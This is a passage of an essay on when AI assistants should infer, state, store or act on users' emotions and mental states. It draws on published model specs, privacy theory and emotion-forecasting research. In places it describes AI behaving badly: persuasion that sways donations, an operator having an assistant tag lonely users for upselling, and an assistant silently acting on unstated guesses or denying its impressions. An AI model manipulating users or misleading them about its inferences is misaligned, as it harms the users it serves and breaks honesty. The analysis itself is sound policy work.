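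Earlier research suggests that matching advertisements to the person can change what they buy. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported field experiments on Facebook, reaching more than 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to people's personality produced up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Critics pointed out that Facebook's system had helped decide who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The experiments also concerned lasting traits, not distress.

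AI that openly tries to persuade people can affect what they do with their money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, largely because it supplied more information, faster. A short advertisement cannot supply that much information, but OpenAI lets users message some advertisers through an advertisement. If the lender answered with its own chatbot, a user who clicked at three in the morning could be influenced much more strongly than by the advertisement alone.

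None of these experiments tested people in distress, and doing so ethically would be hard. The employee might still be too tired to notice the advertisement. But the evidence from politics gives a company no good reason to assume that an advertisement timed to someone's fear is harmless, particularly when the company could match the advertisement to the topic of the conversation instead.

Telling people why they are seeing an advertisement when it appears may help them resist manipulation. *Whale You Go Green?* cites research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a timely warning. ChatGPT users can find out why they received an advertisement by opening a menu and selecting "About this ad". More of them would see the explanation if it appeared beside the advertisement, but few lenders would want to pay for a loan offer labelled "chosen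 because you seem worried about money".

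## Which inferences an assistant should refuse to make

Laws and advertising policies mostly limit what companies do with conclusions about users. A developer can also train an assistant to refuse to draw those conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and these apply to text as much as speech. An assistant that followed them well would protect users even where no law on emotion recognition or neural data applies.

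### What developers tell their models

GPT-4o could process speech directly. According to its 2024 system card, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI trained it to refuse requests for judgements that a voice cannot support, such as how intelligent a speaker is. Because a listener can hear an accent, OpenAI wanted the model to answer questions about accents, but cautiously. Refusing only the judgements that lack evidence helps prevent bad guesses, but it doesn't prevent accurate inferences that harm someone. For example, a shaking voice suggests fear, and an employee could have good reason to keep that fear from a manager.

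OpenAI's current rules are in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. A model that refused to infer anything about its users could not do this. One of the Spec's five values is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

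A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec covers what a model may do with memories, earlier conversations and files. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI does not want models to use or mention context "merely because it is available". Models should separate what a user said from what the model inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, they should state their assumption or ask. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. For example, if an employee asks for a blunt email, the model must write one even if it infers that the employee is afraid.

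OpenAI also explicitly asks for contextual integrity. In its example, a user has previously told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example does have an obvious answer, but the employee's email is harder. Three nights without sleep may be the best explanation the employee can give the manager for a poor week, or something the employee very much wants to keep private. OpenAI advises asking about sensitive matters, so the assistant can leave the lost sleep out of the draft and offer to add it.

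Mowshowitz quotes a warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is an angry email. The model can mention that the user may later regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will later think as a choice the user has already made.

Anthropic released Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. According to Lawfare, its values take precedence over any other instructions from Anthropic or a user. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, among other things, to care about users' long-term well-being, and not to assume from inconclusive hints that a user is a child. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

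Both companies also limit what operators, the businesses that build products on their models, can tell a model to do. An operator may restrict Claude to cooking questions or rename it, but Anthropic does not let operators turn Claude against its users' basic interests, for instance by having it manipulate them. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users' but below the Spec's fixed rules. Mowshowitz notes that the latest version puts more emphasis on the exposure of private information as a reason for such rules.

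These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models often fall short. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Before the October revision, it measured compliance rates of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover rules of every kind, so compliance with the rules about users' minds could be higher or lower.

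### Four ways to decline

An assistant can decline to draw a conclusion, state it, store it, act on it, or pass it on. It has much more control over some of these than others.

| What the assistant declines to do | What it can control | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a conclusion | Whether to investigate further | The impression it forms while reading |
| State it | The wording of the reply | Some of what appears in its written reasoning |
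| Store it | Memories it writes itself | Chat logs and summaries that other software creates |
| Act on it or pass it on | Reports, labels and messages it sends | Small shifts in tone, and software that reads the conversation |

An assistant has to make some inferences to understand a message, but it can decline to investigate the user further. Investigating includes asking questions designed to reveal someone's personality, searching months of chats for signs of low mood, and giving the user a score. The assistant can decline these steps because each one is a choice made by the assistant or its operator. That choice matters because the chatbot that Peters and colleagues tested revealed far more about personality when it was instructed to find out.

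An assistant only partly controls what is stored about a user. It can decline to save "possible mood disorder", but it can't stop a separate system from writing a safety summary or the company from keeping the chat. It also can't fully control how a conclusion affects its own replies, since models adapt to users without mentioning it. It has more control over discrete actions, such as sending a report or adding a label to a customer's record.

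Developers need rules for both the model and the software around it. The model's refusals work best when they cover investigating a user's mental state and storing or passing on inferences about it. Instructing the assistant never to form an impression would mostly teach it to hide its impressions.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed the theory of contextual integrity in the 2000s. She judges a flow of information by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "because the law requires it". A change in any of these can breach the norms of the setting even if the information itself stays the same.

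The assistant changes none of these when it uses the employee's remark about sleep to write the email. If it tells the manager about the remark without being asked, it changes the recipient.

The theory relies on settled norms, but few exist for chatbots. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Futurism article suggesting that many people treat chatbots as coworkers or friends instead of tools. A friend may remember a bad week and ask about it later, but it would be strange for a spelling checker to do so. Users who see a chatbot as a friend will therefore disagree with users who see it as a tool about what it may remember.

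Established norms can also be bad. Employees in some workplaces have got used to monitoring software, so it would pass a test based on custom alone. Nissenbaum allows for this by asking whether a practice serves the purposes of its setting, but managers and staff may disagree about what those purposes are.

A more basic problem is that an inference is something the user never sent. The employee mentioned only three sleepless nights, and the assistant inferred a mood disorder. The best response to this problem is to treat the inference as new information, about health instead of sleep, so that storing or sharing it needs its own justification. This works once a conclusion leaves the model, but it offers little guidance on an impression that affects one reply and then disappears.

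### Horiuchi's presumption against some inferences

An inference that meets Horiuchi's threshold is subject to duties but may still be allowed. To identify practices that should not go ahead at all, Horiuchi adds a rule with three parts:

$$(\text{covert or coerced}) \;\land\; (\text{core attribute}) \;\land\; (\text{major decision or manipulation})$$

If all three hold, the practice is presumptively prohibited. The terms have specific meanings.

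| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Covert | The person does not know about the inference or its use at the time, and could not reasonably notice |
| Coerced | Refusing would cost the person something important that the other side controls, and no equivalent alternative exists |
| Core attribute | Mental health, religious or political commitment, intention, or a personality judgement that is highly sensitive or reveals a vulnerability |
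| Major decision | One affecting access or status in work, education, insurance, credit, health care, policing or a similar area |
| Manipulation | Adapting to a weakness the system has inferred, in order to impair the person's considered choice |

Telling the person afterwards does not make a covert inference acceptable. Anyone who wants an exception must prove that the law authorises the practice, that it is necessary and proportionate, and that no less restrictive method would work.

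Another prohibition covers closed loops, in which a system keeps updating its estimate of a person and, without their valid consent or an independent human decision, uses it to steer their treatment, their communication or a consequential choice. Horiuchi excludes low-impact changes to wording, order and pace, so the prohibition does not cover a gentler tone.

Practices that neither prohibition covers fall into three tiers of duty. The highest tier covers major decisions, coercion, and errors that would be serious and hard to reverse. The middle tier covers continuous monitoring, people who are vulnerable because of their age or health, and exposing a core attribute to someone else. The lowest tier covers everything else.

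Horiuchi concedes that the thresholds are "provisional legal decision rules, not validated risk scores". Nobody has tested whether two regulators applying them to the same product would agree, or whether using them would make people better off. Terms such as "substantial disadvantage" are open to interpretation, and Horiuchi accepts that companies may classify their own products strategically.

The rule also leaves a gap because it applies only when all three parts hold. A company could secretly conclude that a user has a mood disorder, keep a record of that for years and use it to make its chatbot more appealing. Unless somebody showed that this was manipulation, the practice would remain in one of the tiers. Horiuchi adds that its place in a tier would not excuse the secrecy, but the company could continue.

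The rule is also harder for an assistant to apply than for the regulators and companies Horiuchi wrote it for. They can find out whether an employer told its staff about a scoring system, but an assistant sees only the request and has to guess.

The tiers include duties to validate a system, but accuracy does not affect whether a practice is presumptively prohibited. Accuracy is not a factor in contextual integrity either. A worthless guess could therefore pass both tests if it reached an acceptable recipient and nothing important depended on it. An assistant also still needs to ask the older question that OpenAI raised about GPT-4o, which is whether the input can support the conclusion at all.

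### Eight requests

The table applies the two tests to eight things an assistant might do. Horiuchi classifies one of them, an employer's score for emotional instability, and the other seven extend the scheme to new cases.

| Request | Does the use fit the setting? | Horiuchi's scheme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the tone of a reply to the sleepless employee | Yes | Lowest tier at most | Do it, and store nothing |
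| "Do I sound depressed?" | Yes | Usually lowest tier | Describe the words without diagnosing |
| Notice that a student is confused | Yes, within the lesson | Middle tier for a child | Do it, and report only the work |
| "Is my partner lying?" | Unclear | Probably middle tier | Refuse a verdict, discuss the messages |
| Rank staff by emotional instability | No | Prohibited if covert or coerced, otherwise highest tier | Refuse |
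| Tag lonely users for upselling | No | Prohibited if covert and manipulative | Refuse |
| Notice signs of suicidal intent | Yes, within the conversation | Highest tier if it can trigger a drastic response | Ask, and offer help |
| "What have you concluded about me?" | Yes, if the user is the one asking | Lowest tier | Answer |

Replying in a gentler tone uses the remark about sleep as the employee intended, and a wrong guess does little harm. The assistant should be more careful about substance. If it infers fear and writes a submissive email, or leaves out the option of asking for leave, it has made the employee's choice for them. It could also offer a firmer version of the email.

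If a user asks "Do I sound depressed?", an assistant can answer, because the question is about how the words come across. It can point to the lines that sound low, say that many readers would hear exhaustion and worry, and explain that only a clinical assessment can establish depression. If the user wants to know more, it can suggest a doctor.

Inoshita gives a reason for an assistant not to issue a verdict on a user's emotion. When many people label the emotion in a message, they disagree. Some of the uncertainty comes from having too few labels, and it shrinks as more people take part. The rest remains however many people take part, because the message is open to more than one reading. A system can be highly confident in one label without having recovered what the message meant to its writer. Inoshita adds the premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot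 recover, and concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say.

The argument works better for feelings than for illnesses. People with depression sometimes don't recognise it, so an assistant need not drop the subject when a user says "I'm fine". Disagreement among readers also shows only that readers are unreliable, which is little evidence of how well writers know themselves. Still, neither objection gives the assistant a better basis for a diagnosis. It can mention what it noticed and leave the user free to disagree.

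An AI tutor needs to notice when a student is confused, and it can have good evidence for this. A student who adds the denominators of two fractions has shown what they misunderstood, and the tutor can check with one more question. The inference becomes risky when it is used outside the lesson. Horiuchi puts attention monitoring in the highest tier if it affects discipline or access to education. The tutor should use the student's confusion to choose its next explanation and keep labels such as "anxious about maths" out of its reports. If a teacher needs a report, the tutor can list the exercises the student got wrong.

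**"Is my partner lying?"** The partner can't respond, and the assistant sees only the texts that a suspicious user chose to paste. People are also bad at detecting lies. In a 2006 review of many experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people distinguished lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Contextual integrity gives no clear answer, because people often show friends a partner's messages for their opinion. Horiuchi's rule doesn't prohibit the inference either, since ending a relationship is not among the major decisions it covers.

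When a user asks whether a partner's messages show that the partner is lying, the lack of evidence is reason enough for an assistant to refuse to give a verdict or a percentage. The assistant can still point out that two messages give different times for the same dinner, suggest innocent explanations and help the user word a question. It should be warier if the user wants every message checked, because the user may be trying to control the partner.

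An assistant should refuse to rank employees by emotional instability, even if the ranking would be accurate. Errors would penalise people for traits they don't have, and even an accurate ranking would show the employer who is least able to cope with pressure, based on messages that staff wrote to do their jobs.

Horiuchi's worked example places the employer's score in the highest tier of permitted practices because it does not assume that the scoring is covert or coerced. However, most people who already have a job cannot realistically refuse their employer's assessment, and finding an equivalent job may take months. On that reading, the score is coerced and all three parts of the rule hold. The outcome depends almost entirely on how strictly a regulator interprets "no functionally equivalent alternative". The assistant can decline the ranking without settling that question, and offer to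 help with an anonymous survey or a fairer distribution of work.

An operator might instruct an assistant to label lonely customers so that a sales system can offer them a more expensive plan. The operator would be using what customers said in conversation to identify who is likely to pay for company. Ifländer and colleagues warn that companies could exploit loneliness commercially, and cite a survey in which 35 percent of EU respondents reported feeling lonely at least some of the time.

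The operator might avoid the word "lonely" and instead ask for a field called "engagement propensity", describing the signs to look for. Horiuchi's threshold depends on what a label does, so renaming the label makes no difference, and an assistant should apply the same reasoning. An operator could also argue that it wants to make a relevant offer and does not intend to impair anyone's choice, which might put the request outside the rule's definition of manipulation. The assistant should still refuse, because the label works against the user it is talking to and the operator can advertise the plan to every customer instead. Refusing would not stop the operator from running its own classifier over the same conversations, so the user also needs legal protection.

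If the employee added "it would be easier if I weren't here", the assistant should consider that they may mean suicide, ask them directly and offer a helpline. Some laws now require a referral in such cases. A mistaken question might briefly surprise the employee, but reviews of the research have found no evidence that asking about suicide makes people more likely to consider it. Under Anthropic's constitution, operators cannot stop Claude from giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

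An assistant should not alert the employee's family or the police on its own judgement. Horiuchi's scheme places a practice in the highest tier if an error would be serious and hard to undo. That tier requires independent validation and a way to stop the process.

KIberblick reports that OpenAI wants its models to give full and correct answers about how they used context, and not to claim that they have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless they know they have. If a user asks "What have you concluded about me?", a good answer would list the stored memories the assistant can see and mark which ones the user stated and which the assistant inferred. It would also mention that the company may hold classifier scores or summaries that the assistant cannot see.

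The assistant cannot inspect its own activations, so anything it adds about its impressions is a new guess made in response to the question, and it should say so. Denying that it had formed any impression would mislead the user. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a comparable rule from Anthropic that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. Only the user has a right to an answer, so if the manager's scheduling software sends the employee's assistant the same question, the assistant should refuse.

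### Better help and silent guesses

Refusing too many inferences would make assistants worse. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much there is to gain from understanding users better. The team built a simulator in which a language model plays a user with unspoken beliefs, goals and moods that change during the conversation. An assistant called the Oracle can see this hidden state and uses it to write its replies. The team then trained ordinary models to produce the Oracle's replies from the visible conversation alone.

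The three trained models improved by between 26.6 and 40.9 percentage points on tests of whether a model's replies follow a user's preferences. Qwen and Llama also improved on all three tests of reasoning about what characters in short stories believe and do. OLMo improved on one of these three tests and got worse on the other two.

These are large gains, but they come from simulated users and separate benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe the hidden states as control variables, not measurements of a real person's mind. The largest gains concern preferences, which users often reveal in what they write, so these gains aren't evidence that a model can detect an illness someone has never mentioned.

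The method may also unintentionally teach a model to assume things it has no evidence for. For example, if the Oracle is given the information that a simulated employee has a newborn baby, it may write a reply that assumes this, and a model may then be trained on that reply without seeing any mention of the baby. The team checked its simulated conversations for consistency, but a reply can be consistent with the hidden state without being supported by the visible conversation.

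None of this conflicts with the verdicts on the eight requests. The trained models use what they infer to help the user and have no access to a file of hidden states. A company could adopt the whole method and still forbid its assistant to store diagnoses, score employees or label customers.

A more serious worry is that a rule against stating guesses doesn't stop the assistant from making them, and it removes the user's chance to correct them. If the assistant writes "you sound frightened of your manager", the employee can reply that the manager is kind and the baby is the problem. The employee may never learn why an email draft is timid if the assistant acts on its guess without stating it.

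OpenAI's rules on personalisation conflict with each other. Mowshowitz summarises them as telling models to work context in silently or naturally when possible. According to KIberblick, OpenAI also wants users never to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Using context silently would make them wonder about this.

An assistant can also do harm by telling users everything it infers. Ifländer and colleagues describe "affective self-alienation," in which long contact with a system gradually reshapes a person's emotional responses until they reflect the system more than the person's own history. An assistant that told the employee every evening how they felt might contribute to this, particularly if it was often wrong and the employee was too tired to argue. Monteiro and colleagues found that the users they studied were least comfortable with intrusive conclusions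 they had not expected.

An assistant can avoid most of this conflict by stating its choices without the guesses about the user's mental state behind them. For example, it could tell an employee, "I've kept this short and left out the lost sleep; should I add it?" The employee can then correct the draft without having to discuss their feelings. The assistant doesn't need to mention a slightly warmer tone. When a guess changes which options it offers, it should tell the user about the change and explain the reason if asked.

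### Declining with a statistical guarantee

A system can also decline because it is unsure. Engineers call this abstention, and Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, show how to attach a mathematical guarantee to it. Their system predicts whether a speaker's emotion is about to differ from what it was the last time that person spoke. It gives each prediction a confidence between 0.5 and 1 and keeps quiet when the confidence is below a threshold $\lambda$. For a conversation $d$, the loss is

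$$L(d,\lambda) = \frac{\text{wrong predictions the system makes}}{\text{all predictions the system makes}}$$

and it counts as 0 if the system makes no predictions.

The developer decides on the highest average loss they will accept, $\alpha$, and runs the system on $n$ conversations for which they have the correct answers. They then choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\tilde{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

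Here $\tilde{R}(\lambda)$ is the average, over those conversations, of each one's worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. Using the worst loss is necessary because a stricter threshold can remove a correct prediction and so raise the share of wrong ones. The term $1/(n+1)$ accounts for the possibility that the next conversation has the maximum possible loss. With 99 conversations and $\alpha = 0.1$, the average loss must be at most about 0.091. If no threshold is strict enough, the system outputs nothing.

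Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss on a new conversation no higher than $\alpha$, as long as the new conversation comes from the same mix as the old ones. It doesn't require the system's confidence scores to be accurate. Poor scores only make the system stay silent more often.

Wen and colleagues tested two models on two collections of conversations at three values of $\alpha$, and the average loss met the target in all twelve combinations. To meet it, the system had to withhold many predictions. It made between 16 and 77 percent of the predictions it could have made on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday written conversations, and between 2 and 11 percent on MELD, which comes from the television series *Friends*.

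Users could easily misread the guarantee, because a conversation in which the system makes no predictions counts as having zero loss. A system that makes no predictions in 90 out of 100 conversations and is wrong half the time in the other ten has an average loss of only 5 percent. Similarly, one model's average loss on MELD was between 0.08 and 0.14, but in the conversations where it made at least one prediction, the average was between 0.51 and 0.57, no better than a coin toss.

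When the researchers set the threshold specifically for warnings that an emotion was about to change, the share of changes one model caught on DailyDialog fell from 66 percent to 6 percent at the strictest setting. Abstention is therefore a poor fit for suicide risk, where staying silent can be the worst error. It is better suited to guesses that an assistant doesn't need to mention, such as that a user seems tired.

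Developers cannot get the same protection by telling an assistant to guess only when it is sure. Wen and colleagues had two language models report their confidence and then discarded the least confident answers. This improved the results of the smaller model, Mistral 7B, in all six comparisons and worsened those of the larger one, Qwen3 14B, in all six. Before relying on its model's reported confidence, a company would have to test whether that confidence separates good guesses from bad ones.

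The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the answers the developer tests against. In collections like these, people other than the writers label the emotions, so a low loss means that the system's answers match the labellers'. Inoshita's point about the writer's own meaning still applies.

Most importantly, abstention only addresses error. As a system becomes more accurate, it has less reason to abstain. One that could measure emotional instability perfectly would never abstain, and would give the employer who asked for a ranking of staff a complete list.
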